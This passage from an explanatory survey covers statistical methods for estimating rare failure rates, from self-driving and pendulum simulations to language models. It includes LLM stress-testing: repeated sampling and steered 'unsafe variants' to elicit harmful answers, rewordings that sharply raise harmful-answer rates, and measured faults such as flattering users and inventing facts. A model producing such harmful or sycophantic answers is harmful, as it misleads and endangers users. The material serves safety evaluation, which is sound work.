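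O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the method to self-driving software on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of a Californian highway. To build a test distribution, they trained several neural networks to imitate drivers in recorded highway traffic and used the differences between the networks to build a probability distribution over driving styles. They chose the distributions of starting positions, angles and speeds themselves. The severity score was the shortest time to collision during a run.

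Under the learned proposal, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster. The proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. Many of these were sideswipes, partly because O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car, so contact with its side was scored as more severe than contact with its front or back.

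For one controller and one definition of danger, 100,000 runs from the learned proposal distribution gave an estimated probability of a dangerous event of 20 in a million, with a standard error of 9 in a million. The same number of random runs gave the same estimate with a standard error of 14 in a million. But learning the proposal had taken another 500,000 runs, and 600,000 random runs would have estimated this one probability more precisely. The method did better with a second controller, which drove from camera images. Learning its proposal took only 20,000 runs, and sampling from it produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as random sampling.

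For the camera-based controller, O'Kelly and colleagues report estimates for four definitions of danger, all lower than the estimates from random runs. In one case the method gave 0.00019 and random sampling gave 0.00043, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The four comparisons overlap, so this may be chance, but a proposal that misses some failures would also give low estimates.

### A failure region that the proposal never visits

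Suppose a collision-avoidance system fails in some head-on encounters, with total probability 0.00001, and in some overtaking encounters, with total probability 0.00009, so the true failure probability is 0.0001. If the search finds the head-on failures first, the proposal may come to sample only head-on encounters. The tester then gets the result from the earlier example, 200 failures in 1,000 draws and an interval from 0.0000088 to 0.0000112. The true value is about nine times the top of that interval. More draws would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

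Meeting the support condition may not help in practice. Suppose the proposal produces an overtaking failure once in a million draws. The estimate is now correct on average, but 99.9% of samples of 1,000 draws contain no overtaking failure and give an estimate of about 0.00001. Most of the other samples contain one, with a weight of 90, which raises the estimate to about 0.09. The tester would therefore almost never see the very large weights that are a standard warning sign of a bad proposal.

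*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* tests the cross-entropy method on a controller that tries to keep a pendulum upright while random forces push it. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the method learned to push it in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 simulations each, its estimates of the failure probability were 54% too low on average, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. A tester who repeated the estimate to check it would therefore have got a similar wrong answer.

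The same 2024 study proposes a method in which a neural network reads the system's current state at each step and outputs a proposal distribution for the next disturbance. The network pushes the pendulum further in whichever direction it already leans, so one proposal covers falls to the left and right. The version of the cross-entropy method in the comparison used a single distribution of forces regardless of the state.

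For a run with many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so small differences build up. After 200 steps, the weight is about 17,000 if every ratio is 1.05 and about 0.00004 if every ratio is 0.95. A few runs can dominate the estimate, so a long simulation needs a proposal that closely matches the real pattern of failures. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the true failure probability.

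| System | Failure probability | Random sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.000020 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 0.000059 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.000022 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0.000066 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The new method had the smallest error on all four systems. The reference probabilities were estimated from 10 million random simulations per system. For the pendulum, that gives about 200 failures and an uncertainty of about 7% in the reference probability, so we can't tell how much of the method's 6% error comes from the method itself.

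A sampling method can find more failures and still estimate their probability less accurately. Moss and colleagues compared ways of choosing inputs on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. When they sampled only where they already expected failures, 71% of runs failed and the estimated failure probability was off by 22%, compared with 4% of runs and a 4% error when they only explored uncertain areas. Combining both strategies with refinement of the boundaries of known failure regions gave the smallest error, 3.6%.

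Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside importance sampling. If the random tests produce several failures, the tester uses their estimate, and otherwise uses the importance sampling estimate. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it only guards against missing failures that are common enough for random tests to find. In the example of the two kinds of encounter, 1,000 random tests would have only about a 9% chance of including an overtaking failure.

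### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* reaches rare failures through a series of less rare events. The tester sets rising severity levels L₁, L₂ and so on, up to failure itself. Since a run must pass every lower level to reach the top one,

p = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × … × P(fail, given the last level before failure).

Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample, even if p is tiny. The usual version sets the levels as it goes along:

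1. Draw a set of inputs from D, run the system and score each run.
2. Set the next level so that 10% of the runs reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the remaining inputs at random until the set is back to its original size.
4. Change each copy by a series of small random moves. Reject any move that takes the severity below the current level, and accept or reject the others by a rule that keeps the inputs in proportion to D.
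5. Repeat from step 2 until at least 10% of the set are failures. The last factor is the share that fail.

The copying keeps the set from shrinking, and the random moves turn identical copies into different inputs. Suppose that a tester uses 1,000 samples per level. Four levels each keep 10%, and the last set contains 300 failures. The estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00003.

The five sets contain 5,000 samples in total, and the same number of random tests would produce only 0.15 failures on average. If the samples within each set were independent, the standard error would be about 20% of the estimate. Random testing would need about 870,000 runs to reach the same precision.

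But the method actually takes more than 5,000 runs, because the system has to run again after each random move. With ten moves per copy, the total is about 41,000 runs. With too few moves, the copies remain too similar and the estimate becomes less reliable.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, tested the method on a problem with known answers. A small neural network with six inputs predicted whether two cars would collide. Other researchers had specified 500 rules for the network, and formal verification had shown that 172 of them could be broken and 328 could not. Webb and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from the region each rule covered, using 10,000 samples per level and 1,000 moves per copy.

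Splitting found violations of all 172 breakable rules, while ten billion random samples missed the violations of 8 of them. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for random sampling. Where failures were common enough for random sampling to measure, the two methods' estimates agreed closely.

If a rule can't be broken, splitting never reaches the top level and would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stopped it when the running estimate fell below a tiny threshold, and reported a probability of zero. This was correct for all 328 unbreakable rules. But the method could also stop after following the score away from a real failure, so a reported zero is not a confidence bound.

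Webb and colleagues also used splitting to track a digit-recognition network during training. The training was meant to protect the network against changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also made errors rarer for changes of up to 0.2. For changes of up to 0.3, errors started becoming more common again after about 20 rounds. Checking only whether any error existed would not have shown these trends.

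### When severity does not rise gradually

Splitting and the cross-entropy method both assume that inputs close to failure score higher than ordinary ones. If the score only records whether a run failed, all passing runs score the same. There are then no intermediate levels for splitting to use, and the cross-entropy method has no basis for preferring some passing runs to others. The tester has to wait for random draws to produce a failure. This is a particular problem for language models whose outputs are graded only as pass or fail.

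A detailed score can also mislead the search. Suppose a software fault makes a collision-avoidance system give a dangerous command at one exact altitude, even if the aircraft begin far apart. Encounters at nearby altitudes end safely with a large gap, so the miss distance gives no sign of the fault. Splitting discards these encounters at the first level and copies ordinary near misses. It may then find some real failures and produce a precise estimate that leaves out the fault. Adding random moves may not help, because getting from an ordinary near miss to the faulty altitude may require passing through encounters below the current severity level.

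Uesato and colleagues found another way to guide the search when failures are yes-or-no. An agent fails more often early in training, often in situations similar to those where the finished agent fails. They recorded these early failures and trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. To search for failures in the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions from D, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate p, they used the same predictions to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling.

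The experiments tested the method on the humanoid agents, where a failure was a fall, and on agents that drove a simulated car around a track, where a failure was a collision with a wall. The table gives the median number of runs to find a failure and the number needed to estimate p to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | Agent | Random tests | With failure predictor | Improvement |
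|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate p | Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate p | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Training a humanoid agent took about 300,000 runs. A tester who ran that many random tests on the median agent would still have had more than a 5% chance of seeing no failure. The predictor reduced the expected time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, not counting the 70 minutes needed to train it.

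The improvement was much larger for finding a failure than for estimating p. A search can return to the few starting conditions that look worst, but an accurate estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against as many as 20 million random runs, which would be impractical for a system that takes a lot of time or compute to run.

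Moss and colleagues handled yes-or-no failures without data from weaker versions. They fitted a Gaussian process to the results so far. This statistical model predicts the chance of failure at untested inputs and the uncertainty of each prediction. They used it to choose the next inputs for the runway detector, and 571 of 999 runs failed. From the model's predictions over a fine grid of inputs, they then calculated that p was about 0.0058, a rate at which 999 random tests would produce about 6 failures. This worked with two input variables, but the grid quickly becomes too large as variables are added.

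The method of Uesato and colleagues can handle more complicated inputs, but it assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to the failures of its weaker versions. If training removes the old failures and introduces a different kind, the predictor predicts a low chance of failure for the inputs that cause the new ones. The proposal then rarely produces those inputs, and the estimate of p is likely to be too low.

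## How likely is a harmful answer to one given prompt?

If a tester fixes the prompt, only the model's own sampling is left to chance. This makes q(x), the probability that the model fails on prompt x, the easiest failure probability to pin down. The tester doesn't need to know how often people send the prompt. Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities also knows the distribution of answers exactly. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model writes one at a time, so an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, … y_L has the probability

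P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, … y_(L−1)).

Engineers who test self-driving cars have to build a probability model of traffic, but a language model comes with its own.

To calculate q exactly, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all the harmful answers, and there are far too many to list. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible answers of just ten tokens.

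### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Many safety tests take only one answer to each prompt, but Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safety training). They first recorded each model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most likely next token, and then sampled the 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1. The benchmark's own judge, a small language model, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring at least 0.75 as harmful.

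| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of requests, and the model may still have refused those requests most of the time. A request with a q of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, compared with 1% for a request with a q of 1 in a million. The last column therefore shows roughly how many requests have a q of 1 in 10,000 or more. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. One of the Llama models gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

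### Sampling from an unsafe variant

The experiment needed more than 15 million answers, so Angell and colleagues looked for a cheaper method. They used importance sampling, with answers in place of inputs. Their proposal distribution was a deliberately unsafe variant of the same model, made by shifting its internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) so that it refused less often. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to

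probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe variant.

Both probabilities are products of token probabilities, so the tester can calculate the weight exactly.

The variant should be unsafe in the same way as the original. If it is too extreme, it writes blunt harmful answers that the original would almost never give, and may miss the hedged ones it does give. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the variant with the original. The blend can also produce every answer the original can. They chose the strength of the change with a form of the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests.

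With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, which the researchers tested on 20 leading questions each. The advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer fault.

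The brute-force check can only test estimates down to about 1 in 10,000. If one of 10,000 sampled answers is harmful, the 95% interval for q runs from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, and requests with no harmful answers had to be left out of the comparison. The method being checked also produces much lower estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. At that rate, a tester would need about 200 billion ordinary samples on average to see one harmful answer. The estimate shows that the original model is very unlikely to give the harmful answers the variant found. But the original may have more likely ways to fail that the variant didn't reproduce, so the estimate is weak evidence that q is that low.

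The results also depend on how well the tester tunes the variant. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. Its average estimate was 31% too low for disinformation requests and 44% too low for hate speech and harassment. But the variant in this rerun gave harmful answers less often than the original model. The rates were 2.3% for the variant and 2.6% for the original on disinformation, and 1.9% and 3.8% on hate speech and harassment. The low estimates may therefore reflect poor tuning more than a flaw in the method. At such high rates, a tester doesn't need importance sampling, since 1,024 ordinary samples would give a standard error of less than 20% of the true rate.

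Liu and colleagues propose a method that needs no unsafe variant. It resembles multilevel splitting, but it works on unfinished answers:

1. Start many answers with the original model, and give them equal weights that add up to 1.
2. Pause after a fixed number of tokens, and group the answers that seem to have similar prospects of becoming harmful.
3. Give every group about the same number of answers, by copying some and dropping others. Share the group's total weight equally among its members.
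4. Continue writing, and repeat. At the end, add up the weights of the harmful answers.

Suppose that 98 of 100 unfinished answers look like refusals and 2 look like the start of real help. After the third step there are 50 of each. The refusals still have a total weight of 0.98 and the other 50 answers share 0.02, so each harmful answer that comes from the second group adds only 0.0004 to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average no matter how the tester forms the groups, but poor groups make it less precise.

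On the same requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was 14% for disinformation and 16% for hate speech and harassment. In a harder test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about 12 times in a million. The best version of the method needed about half as many samples as random sampling for the same precision. This gain is modest, and with 14,336 samples the standard deviation of the estimates was still larger than the probability being estimated.

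Testers can also reuse the samples if the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true rate from 44 to 289 per million. When they reused samples from a proposal built for the old definition, the estimate was 58% too low, because that proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The best version of their own method was off by about 1%.

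### Rewording the request

A precise estimate of q for one prompt may be a poor guide to q for another prompt that means almost the same thing. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective as an attack. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four requests related to biological weapons or similar hazards, which left 309 requests. The researchers then estimated q for all 7,725 rewrites.

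Rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most dangerous rewrite. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 10 million to 28%.

The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, so the researchers drew 100 fresh answers to each original request and to its worst rewrite. In a subset of 100 requests, the share with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewrite for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These answers came from the original models, so the increase doesn't depend on importance sampling.

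The comparison is between one original and the worst of 25 rewrites, so it shows how much q varies with wording, but not that rewording makes a typical request more dangerous. Some rewrites also changed the meaning slightly. For example, one left out the word "trick" from a request in which a customer admits to wanting to trick a shop into giving a refund. Even so, a developer who measures a q of 1 in a million for one wording can't assume that q is similar for other wordings. Angell and colleagues also use the estimates to extrapolate to unseen prompts, which requires a distribution of prompts.

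### Lower bounds from the tree of answers

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds on q, the probability of a harmful answer, instead of estimating it. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree, in which each branch adds one token and has a known probability. If a program finds three different harmful answers with probabilities of 3, 2 and 1 in 10 million, q must be at least their sum, 6 in 10 million. This bound holds whatever shortcuts the program uses to find the answers.

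The program ranks unfinished answers by their probability and by how closely the model's internal activations resemble those of harmful answers, and repeatedly extends the highest-ranked one. When the judge flags an unfinished answer as harmful, the program adds that answer's probability to the bound and stops extending it. This assumes that nothing the model writes afterwards can make the answer harmless.

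An estimate of q can be too high or too low. The lower end of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is usually below q, but it can be above q by chance. Nazeri and colleagues' lower bound is *sound*, meaning that it is never above q if the judge is right. It also never falls as the search continues. But it can be far below q, and it gives no upper limit, so a very small bound is not evidence that a model is safe.

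In the experiments, the tree search sometimes found failures that ordinary sampling missed, and sometimes proved a lower bound far below the failure rate that sampling found. When Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive and each method could generate 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 found no failures and gave an interval from 0 to 5.2%, while the tree search proved that q was at least 4 in 10 million. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked for ways to rob a bank, the judge flagged 8.6% of the ordinary samples, giving an interval from 2.4% to 20.7%, while the tree search proved only that q was at least 4 in a billion. For a question about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the judge flagged 10% of ordinary samples in one setting, while the tree search's proven bound was less than 1 in a quadrillion.

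The bound was probably so low in the last two cases because the model can word a harmful answer in a vast number of ways, each extremely unlikely. The tree search has to find enough of these wordings for their probabilities to add up to a substantial total, whereas ordinary sampling only has to produce some of them. The tree search is therefore most useful when ordinary samples contain no failures. It also gives the developer examples of harmful answers, each with its exact probability.

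In principle, the same tree could prove an upper bound. To show that q is at most 1%, a program would have to find harmless complete answers whose probabilities add up to at least 99%. This might be possible for short answers at a low temperature, but it is impractical for a page of text, which the model can phrase in too many ways to list.

A sound bound is also only as reliable as the judge used to identify harmful answers. Most of these experiments used a list of forbidden words, which in the bank example included "fire" and "gun", so a refusal that mentions a gun would count as a failure. If a person read the flagged answers and removed the mistakes, the probabilities of the remaining answers would still add up to a valid lower bound.

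### Sampling with a Markov chain

Tree search and unsafe variants both need access to the model's internals. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs only the model's completions, the texts it writes to continue a prompt. The method builds a Markov chain, a sequence in which each completion is a random change to the previous one. At each step, the program cuts the current completion at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new completion by the same rule as simulated annealing, based on a score for the property of interest. A number b, which has the same role as β, sets how strongly the chain is biased towards high scores.

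Over a long run, each completion appears in proportion to its original probability multiplied by exp(b × score). Dorman and colleagues ran chains with several values of b, combined their samples with some ordinary ones, and reweighted them all to recover the original probabilities.

They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and measured reading difficulty instead of harm. Every completion was 100 tokens long and continued the same opening about a rhinoceros. They also estimated how often the model wrote text to which it assigned unusually high or low probability. The chains and ordinary sampling each generated about 400 million tokens per measure, but the chains reached completions that were orders of magnitude rarer than anything in the 4.2 million ordinary samples. Some of the hardest texts to read repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times,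 and the model gave this nonsense a fairly high probability.

The estimates for the rarest texts are rough. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some estimates changed by almost their full value, so the team describes them as probably of the right order of magnitude. Like multilevel splitting, the method also needs a score that rises gradually, so a judge that only labels answers "harmful" or "harmless" is little help. The chain also may not reach a very different kind of answer by rewriting the current one. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events whose true probabilities they knew, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

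### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues wanted to check estimates well below the floor of 1 in 10,000. Measuring a probability of 1 in a billion by brute force, with a standard error of 10%, would take about 100 billion samples. They therefore chose events whose probabilities are easier to calculate, such as whether a given token appears anywhere in the answer. At each step, the model's output includes the probability that this token comes next, even if the model picks another. The tester adds up these probabilities until the token first appears or the answer ends, then averages the totals over many answers. The average is an estimate of the event's probability, and even answers in which the token never appears contribute to it.

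They used these reference values to test a method that trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and a version of Google's Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. For single-token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even when training is counted. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

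An error of that size may be acceptable when the question is whether a failure happens once in a million answers or once in a billion. But the result is for events that a computer can recognise exactly. Nobody has yet shown that an estimate of 1 in a billion for a harmful answer is correct. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no comparable shortcut when a language model decides what counts as harmful, and that getting a reliable reference value at such low rates would take a prohibitive amount of computing.

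### When almost every flag is false

False flags affect all of these methods and can make up most of a measured failure rate. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the judge catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable answers. Among 10 million answers, it flags about 100 real failures and 10,000 acceptable answers, so about 99% of the flags are false.

The usual remedy is a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates:

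corrected failure rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

TPR is the fraction of failures that the judge flags, and FPR is the fraction of non-failures that it flags. In the example, the flag rate is about 0.00101, the FPR is 0.001 and the TPR is 1, so the formula gives the true rate of 0.00001.

The tester has to estimate the FPR from answers that people have labelled. If the estimate is 0.00101 instead of 0.001, the corrected failure rate is zero, and if it is 0.00099, the corrected rate is twice the true one. With 10,000 labelled acceptable answers, the FPR estimate would have a standard error of about 0.0003, or 30 times the failure rate. Reducing this error to the size of the failure rate would require about 10 million such answers. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence interval, so a tester who uses it would see that the corrected rate is almost meaningless.

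*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable if the judge is weak, because TPR − FPR is then small. It adds that testers can reuse one set of labelled answers for several models only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on all of them.

Error rates can also differ greatly between sets of answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several judges with human labels. The StrongREJECT judge agreed with the labels on 89.5% of answers in one dataset and 93.0% in another. Even the best judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of the acceptable answers in the first dataset. At that rate, each of Angell and colleagues' requests would have produced hundreds of false flags in 10,000 samples. But for Olmo-3-7B, the StrongREJECT judge flagged nothing on 82% of the requests. If false flags were spread evenly across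 requests, the FPR on Olmo's answers would be no more than about 2 in 100,000. Plain refusals are probably much easier to judge than the answers in the datasets.

Even a false positive rate of 2 in 100,000 could produce a false flag on about 18% of requests, which matches Olmo's total. The rate would have to be about seven times higher to explain Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, so judge error alone is a less likely explanation there. When a request counts as harmful because of one flagged answer in 10,000, a person still needs to read that answer.

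Correcting the rate also takes less work if a person reads the flagged answers. In the example with 10 million answers, a person who read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged answers would find about 10 real failures, enough to estimate the failure rate with a standard error of roughly 30% without knowing the FPR. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar check, in which two people graded 400 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. The researchers then adjusted their success rates for the judge's mistakes. Some rates fell considerably, but repeated sampling still produced many more harmful answers than taking a single greedy one.

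Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, so it doesn't correct the judge's errors. However, an unsafe variant rarely refuses, so a small sample from it may contain none of the refusals that the judge would wrongly flag. The estimate would then leave out those errors, and could be closer to the true rate of harm than the brute-force result that testers use to check it.

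Failures that the judge misses are harder to correct for. If real failures make up 1 in 100,000 answers, a person would have to read a huge number of unflagged answers to find even a few. The tester can measure how many harmful answers from an unsafe variant the judge catches, but these may be more blatant than the original model's and easier to recognise.

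## How can a failure rate be estimated over a whole set of possible prompts?

The failure probability p is the average of q(x) over the test distribution D, so a tester has to construct D before estimating p, and the result depends on both the model and D. A language model gives a probability for every answer to a prompt, but no natural formula gives the probability of the prompt itself. The model can assign a probability to the prompt's text, but this measures how likely the model is to write the prompt, not how likely people are to send it.

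Measuring q(x) precisely on a sample of prompts can still miss rare failures. Suppose a model always fails on 1 prompt in 100,000 and never fails on the rest, so p is 0.00001. A tester who draws 1,000 prompts and measures q exactly for each has a 99% chance of getting zero every time. The tester therefore has to search among prompts as well as answers. Random testing needs only samples from D, but importance sampling also needs the value of D(x) to calculate the weights, and multilevel splitting needs a way to make small changes to a prompt while keeping prompts distributed according to D. Logs of real use provide samples but no formula for D(x) and no rule for making small changes, so researchers have built artificial distributions.

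### Prompts made of random tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, chose distributions simple enough to have an exact formula. They drew each token of the prompt independently, so a prompt made of tokens x₁, x₂, … x_k has the probability

D(x) = D₁(x₁) × D₂(x₂) × … × D_k(x_k).

One of their eight distributions produces English words at their usual frequencies but in random order. Another starts with "He screamed" or "She screamed" and continues with random capital letters and punctuation. They looked for an equally simple event, in which the model's next token was one particular target token. The models always picked their most likely token, so q(x) was always 0 or 1.

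The three models had one, two and four layers, tiny compared with chat models. Wu and Hilton ran them on about 4.3 billion random prompts from each distribution and picked target tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion prompts. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so random sampling was unlikely to produce even one example.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One uses the model's gradients to calculate which tokens in which positions make the target token more likely, and draws those tokens more often. If it makes one token ten times as likely in each of three positions and leaves the other positions unchanged, a prompt with all three tokens gets a weight of 1/1,000. This method draws each token independently, so it can miss a target that appears only when, for example, the last two tokens match. The other method can find such combinations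 because it builds a Markov chain of prompts, changing one token at a time. It did better on the larger models, and the first method did better on the smaller ones.

Importance sampling works only if the search finds prompts that trigger the event, and sometimes no search can. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They therefore also tried to extrapolate from the model's activations. Just before picking a token, each of their models computes a list of 512 numbers. Their main extrapolation method records this list for n random prompts, splits each list into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This gives n² combinations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 prompts, and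 the estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target token. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, so the method may count combinations that no prompt could produce.

On average, both importance sampling methods were more accurate than extrapolation, which was more accurate than random sampling. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can serve as a proposal if the tester can calculate the weights. A language model that writes attack prompts supplies G(x), its probability of writing each prompt, but the tester still needs D(x). They suggest generating the ordinary prompts with a separate language model, which would supply D(x), although the estimate would then apply to the distribution of prompts that model writes.

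### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

An error of one in a million hardly matters if the true probability is 1%, but it is a thousandfold error if the true probability is one in a billion. Wu and Hilton therefore scored each estimate e by its ratio to the true probability p, using the Itakura-Saito loss:

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, which is a problem for importance sampling because it returns zero whenever it finds no example. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. In practice, a tester wouldn't know the true probabilities and couldn't make this adjustment.

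Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

p^(k − 2) × ∫ (t − p) / (t + s)^k dt, with the integral running from p to e.

The small number s prevents division by zero. The exponent k sets how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. With k = 2 and s = 0, the formula gives the Itakura-Saito loss. With k = 1.5 and a negligible s, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both give a loss of about 3.0. For any k, the loss is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting their honest estimate.

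Parulekar and Liu also added their own method to the same benchmark. This method applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of prompts. The severity score is the margin by which the target token leads or trails the most likely other token, so it rises gradually even though the event is yes-or-no. The method first fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations that ordinary prompts produce. It then moves through this distribution in small steps, keeping only activations that score above the current level.

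The best method depended on k. With k = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method on the two-layer model. With k = 2, extrapolation beat splitting, because it tends to overestimate rare events and this loss penalizes overestimates less. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. A developer worried about missing a catastrophe could reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, but would have to accept more false alarms.

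Splitting in activation space can also count failures that no prompt could cause, because some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. Even the reference values are rough at a failure rate of one in a billion, because 4.3 billion random prompts contain only about four failures, which gives a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certificates.

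### Prompts drawn through another model's vocabulary

The methods above need the model's weights, and they count a single token as the event. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present RareTrap in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It needs only prompts and responses, and it scores the whole answer. They applied it to two faults that waste computing power. One is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The other is extreme repetition, which they measure by the share of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are distinct. Both faults have natural severity scores, which provide the intermediate levels that multilevel splitting needs.

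To get a distribution that splitting can use, RareTrap turns random numbers into text with the help of a second language model, the *surrogate*. Every language model represents each token in its vocabulary as a point in a space with many dimensions, called an embedding. RareTrap makes a prompt in four steps:

1. Draw 200 numbers from a standard normal distribution. Call this list z.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, rotate z in a different way, then shift and stretch the result so that it falls roughly where the surrogate's token embeddings lie. The rotations are random, but the program chooses them once and keeps them for the whole test.
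3. At each position, pick the token whose embedding is nearest.
4. Join the 40 tokens into text and send it to the model under test.

The probability of a prompt is the total probability of all the lists z that lead to it. The tester never has to calculate this, because splitting makes small random changes to z, accepts or rejects them using the normal distribution's formula, and runs the resulting prompt to check whether the severity is still above the current level.

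For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The top 10% of runs passed each of the first three levels, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335.

This took 3,700 runs, in which random sampling would have produced about one failure. GPT-5.4, the other commercial model in the study, had an estimated rate of 1.3%. In nearly all of its failures, hidden reasoning used up the whole limit, so the user would have received no text.

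Eshra and colleagues report that the method needs as few as 200 runs, but this figure applies only to common failures. If at least 20 of the first 200 random prompts cause a failure, the program reports that share as the failure rate and stops without splitting. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, failed on all 200 prompts. The tests that used splitting took 1,900 to 3,700 runs, and the lowest estimated failure rate was about 1 in 4,300.

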